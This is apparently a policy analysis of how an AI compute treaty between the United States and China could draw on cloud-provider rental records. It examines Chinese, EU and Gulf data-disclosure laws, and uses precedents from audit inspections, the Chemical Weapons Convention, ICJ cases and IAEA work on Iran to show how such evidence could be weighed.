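The estimate for Chinese providers follows from the size of China's chip stock. If Chinese companies rented every chip they own to Americans, their reports would cover only about 11% of America's 16 million H100-equivalents. To cover 1%, they would have to rent out 160,000 H100-equivalents, about 9% of what they own, and they already have too few chips for themselves.

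Equal reporting duties would therefore tell Washington much more than Beijing. Washington could learn about a third of China's AI compute, while Beijing could learn about a few percent of America's. This gives China a stronger reason to ask for reports on American companies' own chips as well.

The gap is smaller in absolute terms. Nscale's contract with Microsoft is about half the size of all the Chinese rentals in ChinaTalk's estimate, and it would be enough for a very large training run. If the treaty were meant to catch individual runs above a limit, reports about Microsoft could matter to China even though they covered only 3% of the American total.

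Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI gives for the Johor campus, this would be about 1.85 million H100-equivalents, four times ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips. Foreign providers would then have records of only about 24% of China's compute. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records with China, which is some evidence of large-scale smuggling. But the gap includes ordinary servers, and China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where they go first.

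China's domestic construction will also reduce the share. Foreign providers hold no records of two large sites in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one, a Huawei site, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 in early 2028. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, the other, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 and should reach 388,000 in late 2027.

### The effect of the November rule

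The rule on remote access took effect only on 19 November 2026, and most reports about its effects rely on unnamed sources. The reports agree that suppliers are avoiding Chinese customers altogether, which is more than the rule requires.

Nvidia had begun to restrict such business before the rule came out. Early in November, Udinmwen reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) that Nvidia wanted cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign capacity while they could. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises an account from three unnamed people that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity overseas. If the provider resold that capacity, the foreign operator would not know who was actually using it.

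A week after the rule took effect, chip sellers were telling neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) that they could not buy Nvidia products if they rented any computing to Chinese companies. The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026), which relays a CNBC story, adds that sellers were looking for new buyers for chips intended for data centres with Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

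AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. Tencent's deal in Japan cost about $80,000 per chip. At that price, $12.58 billion would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese rentals. The comparison is rough because prices vary, and some of the business may only be delayed or unrelated to China.

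If Chinese companies rented half as much computing from foreign providers and did not replace it, those providers' records would cover 22% of China's compute instead of 36%. If the companies replaced it with chips at home, the share would be 18%.

The remaining records could also become less useful. The House committee describes companies that train their best models abroad and use domestic chips mainly to run finished ones. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may now do the opposite, training at home and using foreign chips mainly to run finished models. Foreign invoices would then provide little evidence about compliance with a treaty that limits training.

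Chinese customers could also look for providers that American law does not reach. Few such providers have advanced chips, because the rule applies to American chips wherever they are. The most likely alternatives are data centres with Chinese chips, which are scarce abroad, and operators that already have American chips and are willing to hide their customers. Neither is likely to give Washington accurate records.

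Washington would have more evidence if Chinese companies rented computing inside the United States, because American investigators could obtain records there more easily than in Malaysia. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage such rentals, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States. But Chinese companies know that their records would be easier to obtain there, and the House bill on remote access would let BIS restrict these rentals too if it became law.

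The crackdown is also producing new records. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia is an American company, so Washington could demand these lists, which would cover providers in many countries. But the lists would show planned rather than actual use, and a neocloud that would lose its supply by naming a Chinese customer has a strong incentive to omit the name.

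The licence applications may also reveal little, because operators that serve large Chinese customers can end the leases before the February deadline and never apply. Their old contracts and invoices would then be the best evidence of what Chinese companies rented in 2025 and 2026. Most of those leases did not need a licence at the time, so the American duty to keep export records for five years may not cover them. In that case, some operators could lawfully delete the files before any treaty body asked for them.

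## Whether Chinese, European and Gulf providers could lawfully report

An operator that keeps its old contracts may still be barred from showing them to anyone abroad. China and the European Union have laws that stop companies from handing records to foreign authorities, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have rules of their own. Most of these laws make an exception for treaties, so they are a smaller obstacle than they appear. A treaty would still need domestic laws to put it into effect, and in the Gulf it would have to deal with promises that local companies have already made to the US government.

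### What Beijing can get from Chinese providers

Chinese officials have ample power to obtain records from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Companies that sell network services in China must check a customer's real identity before signing a contract, a duty that the US Commerce Department proposed for American cloud providers in 2024 but never imposed. Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security officers need data to investigate a crime or protect national security.

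Chinese providers also report regularly. They need a telecommunications licence, must send the regulator an annual report, and connect their systems to the regulator's to supply basic data about their sites and customers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes national totals, and put China's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops (788 × 10^18 operations per second) in mid-2025. One H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so the total is equivalent to roughly 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's later estimate for chips inside China was higher, at 1.8 million, partly because it included smuggled chips, which their owners are unlikely to report.

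No published Chinese rule appears to require providers to report how many chip-hours each customer used. But the figures are in their billing systems, so Beijing could get them without new technology.

### Chinese limits on disclosure abroad

| Rule | What it restricts | What it could cover in a provider report |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval | Invoices and usage logs |
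| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | The same, for personal information | Names of owners and staff |
| State Secrets Law, Article 28 | Sending secret material out of the country without approval | Leases to the army, and anything else officials classify |
| State Council Decree 835 (2026) | Helping to carry out foreign measures that China has declared unlawful | Any record that a foreign government demands under such a measure |

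Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, available in English on the UN's Cyber Policy Portal, is the provision that matters most for invoices. Chinese authorities handle requests from foreign courts and law enforcement agencies under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Without their approval, nobody in China may give those bodies data stored in the country. A company that hands over data without approval risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). Gibson Dunn (2021) points out that the law does not name the authority that grants approval, so asking for it isn't simple.

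A Chinese provider could argue that Article 36 does not cover its treaty reports. An international treaty body may not count as a foreign court or law enforcement agency, and Alibaba may store the invoices for its Malaysian data centre in Malaysia rather than China. But a cautious company would ask Beijing before relying on these arguments.

Article 36 could also affect Chinese customers. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) says it is unclear whether a company needs approval to give data to a private party abroad when that party will pass it to a court. The Shanghai company in the Malaysian example would face similar uncertainty if it signed weekly receipts for its American provider, knowing they might go to a treaty body. China would have to give permission to customers as well as to providers.

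The law on personal information is easier to comply with, because a report that names only companies contains little personal information. Naming beneficial owners would be harder, since they are people. The law's penalties are heavier, at up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover.

State secrets are the hardest obstacle to lawful reporting. Chinese officials can classify economic and technological information as well as military plans. A provider that knew its tenant was an army research institute could not report the lease without approval, and no treaty is likely to change that. It would be more realistic to let the government file those entries itself, which would make Beijing responsible for any that were missing.

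### Decree 835

The newest of these rules, Decree 835, took effect on 7 April 2026. It allows the Ministry of Justice to declare a foreign government's measure to be unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. The ministry considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has enough connection with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. After a declaration, nobody may carry out the measure or help carry it out, but Chinese companies can apply for an exemption.

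The ministry made two declarations in the first five months, both about EU investigations of foreign subsidies. The first concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 European Commission officials inspected its offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for employees' emails, which were on the parent company's servers in China. Nuctech refused, citing Chinese law, and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the request.

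The court declined in an interim ruling. According to Freshfields, it noted that Nuctech would break the Chinese laws it had cited only if it disclosed the data without approval, and that Nuctech did not claim to have sought approval. The General Court heard the main case in April 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, and on 15 May the Chinese ministry declared the Commission's demands unlawful.

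The second declaration, in August, concerned the Commission's investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* points out that China objected to the demands for information from inside China but did not dispute the EU's right to review JD.com's business or try to stop the investigation. The ministry did not specify which demands it meant, so banks and suppliers had to guess what they could still provide.

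The decree could also affect American cloud providers, especially those with large businesses in China. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* lists export controls among the foreign measures that China could declare unlawful. China's foreign ministry has already called the November chip rule "long-arm jurisdiction". If the justice ministry formally declared the rule unlawful, a provider that named the Shanghai company in a licence application could end up on a new Malicious Entity List. China could then freeze the provider's Chinese assets or stop it trading with Chinese companies, and could extend the penalties to its affiliates.

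China had not publicly used the harshest of these powers when CMS wrote its analysis. Nobody was on the list, and no published case showed how a company could get an exemption. On 30 November 2026, three US departments and agencies warned businesses about China's new laws. China's commerce ministry replied that the laws were defensive and that companies that obeyed them had nothing to worry about, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

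The decree would apply differently to reports under a treaty that China had joined. Article 4, in the translation of Xinhua's *Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), allows China and another state that claim jurisdiction over the same conduct to settle the matter by treaty. A reporting duty that China had accepted by treaty could hardly count as unlawful foreign jurisdiction. The decree therefore adds to the legal difference between records that Washington compels and reports under a common treaty.

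### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

China has already made an exception of this kind for accountants. Since 2002, American law has required a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China refused for years to allow these inspections. Its securities regulator restricted American access to audit papers in 2009, citing national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*, and a 2013 memorandum did not lead to full inspections.

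In 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022, with the first bans less than two years away, the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting them. The PCAOB could also see complete audit papers, keep what it needed and question the auditors directly.

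China's regulator described the same agreement differently. It stressed that the Americans would receive papers through the Chinese authorities, and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the Americans got the information they wanted and China could say that its own officials had supplied it.

The inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn and examined eight audits by two firms. In December the PCAOB found that it had been given complete access for the first time. According to a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reproduced by the legal publisher CCH, China had complied with the terms "at least in 2022". The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, and in November 2023 the PCAOB imposed penalties of $7.9 million on Chinese firms and accountants. Regular inspections continued, and by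 mid-2025 the board had not withdrawn its finding of full access.

China also amended its law in February 2023, dropping a rule that its regulators should take the lead in on-site inspections of this kind. The change was small, which suggests that the earlier refusal had more to do with policy than with law.

The agreement is the best evidence that China will let a rival's officials choose which Chinese company records to examine. But Beijing first removed some of the most sensitive companies. Two weeks before it signed, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China could prepare for a compute treaty in the same way, by moving sensitive work from commercial providers to government-run data centres.

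### Visits to check exported goods

American officials also visit Chinese companies to check that buyers are using controlled American goods as promised. In April 2004 a Chinese vice-minister of commerce and an American under secretary exchanged letters setting out how these visits would work, according to BIS. Officials can check a buyer before the United States grants a licence or look for the goods after delivery. China's commerce ministry arranges the visits.

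This gives China an easy way to stop the visits, and it once allowed none for more than two years. In October 2022 BIS set a 60-day deadline for completing a check. If the deadline passed, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with American suppliers harder. After another 60 days it could begin moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut off American goods almost entirely. Two months later a senior official noticed a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). BIS completed more than 130 checks in the following year.

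The timing makes the threat a very likely cause. By contrast, BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Russia had already lost most American technology after invading Ukraine, so it had much less to gain by cooperating. Chinese cooperation was incomplete, though, since BIS added three more Chinese companies to the Unverified List in October 2024.

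Officials could use these visits to count AI chips. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS can license H200s for data centres in China, and a treaty body could use an official's count to check a data centre's entry in a chip register. The official would not learn who was renting the chips.

A Chinese ministry or regulator controlled the practical arrangements for both the audit inspections and these visits, and a compute treaty could do the same. The pressure that made China cooperate is harder to reproduce while Washington is reducing Chinese access to chips, because China has less access left to lose.

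### The European Union

European governments can already compel their providers to disclose data in individual cases. Since August 2026, a prosecutor in one EU country has been able to order a provider in another to hand over a customer's data in a criminal investigation. The EU also collects some regular reports about data centres and AI models.

| Report | Who files it | What it contains | What is missing |
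|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre energy database | Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Power, energy and water use, and server capacity | Tenants and AI chips by type |
| Notice under the AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | The fact that a model has passed the threshold | Who rented out the chips |
| Technical documents under the AI Act | Developers, if the EU's AI Office asks | Training time and total computation | Leases and invoices |

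The EU's energy database covers data centres of at least 500 kilowatts, a level reached with about 400 H100s. It should therefore include every site that could hold a large lease, except those used only for defence. The EU publishes only aggregated figures from the database.

The AI Act applies to models sold in Europe even if they were trained elsewhere. If the Shanghai company used its Malaysian lease for a single run of 3 × 10^25 operations and then sold the model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold. The Commission would know about the model but not about the lease. If the company sold the model only in China, it would not have to notify the Commission.

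European providers would need a legal basis before they reported customers to a treaty body. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an order from a foreign court or authority to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without one, companies can sometimes still transfer the data on other grounds in the regulation. The GDPR does not protect information about companies as such, so it would affect a report mainly where the form named individual owners.

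Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, sets a similar rule for non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. If no treaty covers a foreign order and compliance might break European law, the provider may comply only if the order is specific and gives reasons, and a foreign court can review the provider's objections and take account of European legal interests. A standing demand for quarterly reports on every large customer would probably not be specific enough, because it would not be about any particular suspect. Lawyers could also dispute whether a provider's own billing records are the kind of data that Article 32 protects.

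France, the home of OVHcloud, has an older law of this type. Since 1980 it has prohibited people from giving foreign authorities economic or technical information that could harm French sovereignty or essential economic interests. The ban applies "subject to" treaties, so it resembles China's Article 36.

The EU has solved this kind of problem with a treaty before. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly ordered SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, to supply records from its American data centre. Newspapers revealed this in 2006, and Belgium's privacy regulator found that SWIFT had broken European rules. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a first agreement to continue the transfers, but it accepted a revised one that July. The revised agreement requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check that each American request meets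 the agreed terms. A cloud treaty might need a similar European check to win the Parliament's approval.

EU policymakers have since become more suspicious of American access to data. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published in June, notes that three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market and that foreign laws may force such companies to hand over data. It would create audited levels of "sovereignty" for cloud services, which public bodies would use when choosing a provider. Identifying who rents AI chips is not among its four stated aims.

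The Act is still a proposal, so legislators could add a reporting duty to it, or create one in a separate regulation once a treaty existed. Each member state is responsible for its own national security, so reports on military customers would probably need the agreement of all 27 governments.

### The Gulf

The UAE and Saudi governments would have little trouble getting records from the main local providers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, the AI group that owns Core42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the kingdom's national AI company.

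Limits on disclosure are less uniform in the Gulf than in Europe. The UAE has a federal law on personal data, and two financial free zones have their own. The UAE's criminal code is probably more important for invoices, because it bans revealing secrets learned through work unless the law or the person concerned allows it. Saudi cloud rules bar providers from giving customer data to outsiders, including foreign governments, unless Saudi law permits it or the customer agrees. Either country could authorise treaty reports by decree.

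Lawful reporting would be more difficult for "data embassies", which are data centres, or parts of them, that operate under another country's law. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of government records with protection like that of a diplomatic mission. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data in its data centres remain under the law of the customers' home country. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 goes further. It would let foreign governments have their own data centres in the kingdom with diplomatic-style privileges, and let private providers host customers under a chosen foreign country's law. France and the UAE announced plans for virtual data embassies the same year.

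These arrangements conflict with the idea that the host country collects the reports. If China put 10,000 chips in a data embassy near Riyadh, Saudi officials might have no right to ask what the chips were doing. A treaty could require the host to report the number of chips and their power use, which it can learn from import records and the electricity company. It could also require the guest country to declare the computing as its own.

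G42 and Humain also have obligations to the United States. In November 2025 the US government allowed each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 87,500 H100-equivalents. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 runs the chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls approved under US guidelines, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*.

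The detailed terms do not seem to be public. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Washington to publish them, mainly to help companies plan their investments. Publication would also help a treaty, because China cannot otherwise know whether BIS sees G42's customer lists before anyone else, or whether G42 may share them with an international body. G42 needs more licences to expand, so it would also have a reason to please Washington in any dispute. A report from Abu Dhabi about a Chinese customer would therefore be less independent of the United States than it looked.

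Gulf reports about American customers could be more valuable to China. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. At the ratio of computing to power used earlier for smuggled chips, the finished campus would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad in total. If the UAE collected reports from every operator on its territory, Beijing would learn about some of the most important American computing from a government other than Washington. The United States might try to prevent this through its licence conditions, so a treaty should bar export licences from restricting reports.

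### From treaty to company

A treaty binds governments, so each one needs a domestic law before it can punish a company for failing to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), again a useful model, requires each member to pass such a law, set penalties and appoint a national authority to deal with the international organisation in The Hague. Companies send their figures to their own government, which checks them and forwards a declaration to that organisation.

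China issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its chemical companies have supplied data and received international inspectors ever since. Article 36 of the Data Security Law came later but did not end this reporting. A State Council regulation on cloud providers could work in the same way, with the industry ministry collecting the reports. The regulation could count as the approval Article 36 requires, so companies would not have to apply each time.

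The United States was slower to implement the CWC, which took effect in April 1997. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the rules for companies came out at the end of 1999, so American chemical companies made their declarations about three years late. A similar delay in a compute treaty would span several generations of AI models. The drafters could prevent it by making the treaty take effect only after China and the United States had both passed their laws and run a trial quarter of reports.

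Implementing laws can also add exceptions that a treaty does not contain. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress added a similar clause for cloud reports, China would surely copy it, and both countries could then leave the most important leases out of their reports. The treaty should include a model law and require each government to submit its own version for review before the first reports are due.

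The penalties would have to deter very large companies. Under the American CWC law, a company could originally be fined up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection. A provider that earns hundreds of millions of dollars from one lease would ignore a fine that small. The GDPR's maximum for unlawful transfers, 4% of worldwide turnover, would be a better guide. Governments could also suspend a provider's right to buy more AI chips, although China would object if the suspension applied only to American chips.

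### Companies under conflicting orders

Large providers have subsidiaries in many countries, so several governments can give them orders about the same record. In the Malaysian example, the United States can demand the lease from the American parent, and Malaysia can demand it from the local subsidiary. If China had declared the American demand unlawful, it could threaten the provider's business in Shanghai.

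*China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) explains that neither the EU nor China accepts another state's order as an excuse for a company to break its law. Nuctech's European subsidiaries could therefore face European fines if they withheld the emails and Chinese penalties if they produced them.

American judges weigh foreign law, but a company that relies on it can still lose. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korea's finances. The banks said Chinese law required the US government to ask Beijing for the records. The court accepted that the two countries' laws conflicted, but it also accepted the US government's evidence that earlier requests to Beijing had produced little.

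A reciprocal treaty could prevent most of these conflicts if operators reported only to the country where the chips were, and every other member agreed not to punish them for it under its secrecy or blocking laws. A company that received a conflicting order could refer it to the two governments, but it would have to keep reporting while they negotiated.

This would not protect a company from a state outside the treaty. It would also be less effective if a local subsidiary could not produce the records on its own. If Alibaba kept the billing data for its German customers on servers in Hangzhou, German officials could fine the subsidiary but could not make staff in China send it. The treaty should therefore require operators to keep a complete copy of the records in the country where the chips are, from the first day of the lease.

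## How an international body could weigh records a rival government compelled

If Malaysia refused to share its local copy, the treaty body's only evidence about the Shanghai company's lease might be an invoice that Washington had compelled the American provider to produce. Courts and inspectorates have dealt with evidence from interested governments for decades. They rarely refuse to consider it, but they usually want further evidence before finding that a state has broken its obligations.

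### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states, faced this problem in its first case. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Albanian part of the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 mines there. Britain blamed Albania but could not prove who had laid them.

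Britain's main witness was a naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The ICJ (1949) sent two naval experts to the port to check his account. It treated what other people had told him as mere allegation, and decided that what he had seen did not prove the ships had laid mines off Albania, because a charge "of such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty.

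The court still held Albania liable because it concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn ships. Albania's control of its own waters did not by itself prove this knowledge or shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a state may have to explain what happened on its territory, and it cannot merely plead ignorance. Since the injured state usually can't collect evidence there, it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

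Several facts in this case supported the same conclusion. Albania had watched the channel closely and fired on foreign ships. The court's experts calculated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area, and they must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation.

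Nobody has exclusive control of the evidence about the Malaysian lease. The United States can get the provider's books, China can get the customer's, and Malaysia has authority over the building. Under the Corfu reasoning, the treaty body could ask China for an explanation and the Shanghai company's accounts, and the United States for the rest of the provider's ledger. It could not assume that China knew about the lease just because the customer was Chinese.

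The treaty body would need facts comparable to those about Albania's coastal lookouts to show that Beijing knew. Chinese companies generally have to file a record with the tax authorities when they pay more than $50,000 abroad for services, so a government office would probably have a record of a large payment from Shanghai. But the officials who drafted the declaration may never have seen the filing, and the company could have paid through a subsidiary in Singapore.

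The case also bears on China's objection to how the United States obtains records. The British navy had swept the mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The court ruled that this had violated Albania's sovereignty but still used the mines as evidence. A treaty body that followed this example could agree with China that an American order was improper and still consider the invoice as evidence. If China wanted such records excluded, it would have to get that written into the treaty.

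### Tests for an interested party's evidence

The court developed more detailed tests in two later cases. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for mining its harbours and supporting rebels, and won in 1986 after the United States withdrew from the proceedings. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in June 1999 over its military intervention, and the court ruled in December 2005 (ICJ, *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005*).

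In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ warned that widespread reports of a fact may all derive from one source, in which case they are worth no more than that source. This matters for cloud records because other documents can easily repeat them. The provider's invoice, its licence application, a State Department summary and a newspaper story quoting an official could all come from one entry in the provider's billing system. If so, a treaty body should count them as one piece of evidence.

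Material that a party prepares for a dispute also gets less weight. The Congo accused Uganda of joining an airborne attack on Kitona and offered a pilot's account of seeing Ugandans beforehand. An official of a Congolese military security service had interviewed him more than three years after the attack and 20 months after the case began. The ICJ did not consider that setting conducive to impartiality. A routine invoice would pass this test, as it would under the American rule on business records. A spreadsheet that the provider's lawyers compiled after a subpoena would fail both, so the treaty body should ask for the original entries and add them up itself.

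The court prefers records that people with direct knowledge made at the time. A billing record meets this test for the chip-hours but not for the customer's identity, which the provider usually learns second-hand. The court gives little weight to second-hand testimony, so a treaty body could accept the 21.6 million chip-hours and still doubt that the customer was the Shanghai company.

Documents from the time of the events can also harm the side that relies on them. In August and September 1998, Congolese officials blamed the Kitona attack on Rwanda without mentioning Uganda. The court counted this against the Congo's later claim that Uganda took part, and found the claim unproved, although the Congo won much of the rest of its case. A treaty body should similarly ask what the American provider told its own government when the lease began. If the provider called the customer Singaporean at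 that time, it would have to explain why it changed its mind.

Courts put more trust in statements that harm the person making them. The commander of Uganda's forces told a Ugandan inquiry that Beni, a town in eastern Congo, was captured on 7 August 1998, and the court relied on his statement. By the same reasoning, a provider that discloses an unlicensed lease is more believable than one with nothing to lose. It is less believable if investigators have offered it a lower penalty for naming Chinese customers. The most persuasive admission would come from China, as an amended declaration or the Shanghai company's accounts.

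The court also favours witnesses who gain nothing from the result. It treated ministers' statements from both Nicaragua and the United States with "great reserve", unless a statement went against the minister's own country's interests or the other side did not dispute it. Malaysia would have less at stake than either Washington or Beijing, but it would not be a neutral witness because it wants American chips and Chinese customers.

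These tests leave judges a lot of discretion, and the losing side may think they have used it unfairly. Kateka complained in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* that the court had not treated the two sides' material even-handedly in the Congo case. Uganda had appointed him, so he was hardly neutral. Still, a treaty body could make such a complaint harder to sustain by publishing its tests in advance and explaining in writing how it had applied them to American and Chinese records.

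### The intelligence on Iran

Even doubtful evidence can be useful to inspectors, because they can often check it on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used other governments' intelligence in this way, and has sometimes rejected it. In February 2003 the United States gave it letters that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. One bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before the letter's date. The agency compared the letters with genuine documents and told the Security Council in March that they were not authentic.

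In 2005 the agency learned of a much larger collection of documents about Iran, supplied by one member state. They described work on uranium, high explosives and a missile that could carry a new payload. The collection, which the agency called the "alleged studies" documentation, contained over a thousand pages of letters, reports and engineering drawings, along with videos.

The agency showed Iran some of the material in 2008. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated". The assessment concentrated on faults in the documents' form and format. Iran's admissions about names were weak evidence that the documents were genuine, because a competent forger would also have used real names. But Iran was also at a disadvantage, because much of the material had reached the agency only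 in electronic form and the supplier had not allowed the agency to give Iran copies.

In its November report, the IAEA (2011) judged the information "overall, credible" and explained why. It had questioned the supplying state about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten other states had provided information such as procurement, travel and financial records. The agency had also studied satellite images, interviewed people who had taken part in the work, and used what Iran had told it. The material was consistent in its technical content, the people and organisations involved, and dates.

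This judgement covered the collection as a whole, so some pages might still not have been genuine. The agency described its sources as independent, but outsiders could not check this. Allied intelligence services share information, so ten governments might have been passing on the work of two or three. The report was more convincing where the agency had traced a fact itself. For instance, it had established by three separate routes that a foreign explosives expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. One route was an interview with the expert.

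Even that fact had two interpretations, because other states thought the expert had helped Iran develop explosives for a nuclear weapon, while Iran later said he had worked on making tiny diamonds. A treaty body could similarly use provider records to establish that a Chinese company rented 10,000 chips without learning what the company did with them.

### Russia's objections and the 2011 vote

Russia called the 2011 report politicised and said it contained little that was new. In a wider debate about the agency's methods over the next few years, Russian diplomats objected to conclusions based on information from third parties, especially intelligence services. They wanted the agency to reveal the source of such information and to let the accused state defend itself openly.

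Their demand would have made forgeries easier to expose, but it would also have deterred governments from sharing evidence that could identify an agent or a secret method of collection. Invoices carry less of this risk. If a provider supplied one under an ordinary legal order, Washington could usually name the source without exposing a spy. A compute treaty could therefore require more openness about provider records than the agency could require about Iranian documents.

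The agency's 35-member Board of Governors adopted a resolution on the report in November 2011 by 32 votes to 2, with China and Russia both in favor. The resolution expressed concern and called for more intensive dialogue, but set no deadline and imposed no penalty. In December, Iran sent the agency an explanatory note giving its own view of the report, and the agency circulated the note (Iran, 2011).

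China supported a resolution based on a report that relied partly on intelligence from China's rivals. Its vote is useful evidence about how it might respond to compelled records, although China was not the accused and the resolution only asked Iran to talk.

### The 2015 assessment

Iran and the agency agreed on a timetable for settling the old questions in July 2015, when Iran also reached a nuclear deal with six world powers. Iran submitted written explanations in August, and the agency replied with questions in September. Their experts then met several times in Iran, and inspectors visited some of the disputed sites. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) gives the results. The table shows what it concluded about some of the earlier information.

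| Earlier information | What the agency did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iran had installed a chamber for explosives tests at Parchin, a military site, in 2000 | Analysed samples from the building and obtained new satellite images | The evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, but the chamber was no longer there |
| Workshops had made parts for a new missile payload | Visited two workshops and watched videos of three | The workshops matched the documents |
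| Iran had experimented with devices to start a nuclear explosion | Reviewed the evidence | One indicator was weaker than the agency had thought |
| A laboratory's stock of uranium was smaller than its records implied | Re-evaluated the figures | The gap was within the margin of error |

The agency's work at Parchin shows the value and limits of a second source. Iran said the building had stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained no trace of the compounds that long-term storage would have left. When Iran produced an aerial photograph to challenge the agency's satellite images, the agency obtained new images from several sources, which supported its earlier view that a large cylinder had stood there in the summer of 2000.

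But the agency first asked to visit in February 2012 and did not get in until September 2015. By then Iran had altered the main building, demolished five others and scraped the ground, which "seriously undermined" the inspection. A company could edit its accounts much faster, so a treaty body should order the provider and the customer to preserve their records when it first asks about a lease.

The agency had verified that the workshops in the documents existed and had suitable equipment, but not that anybody had made nuclear weapon parts there. Finding the data centre named on the Malaysian invoice would be equally limited evidence.

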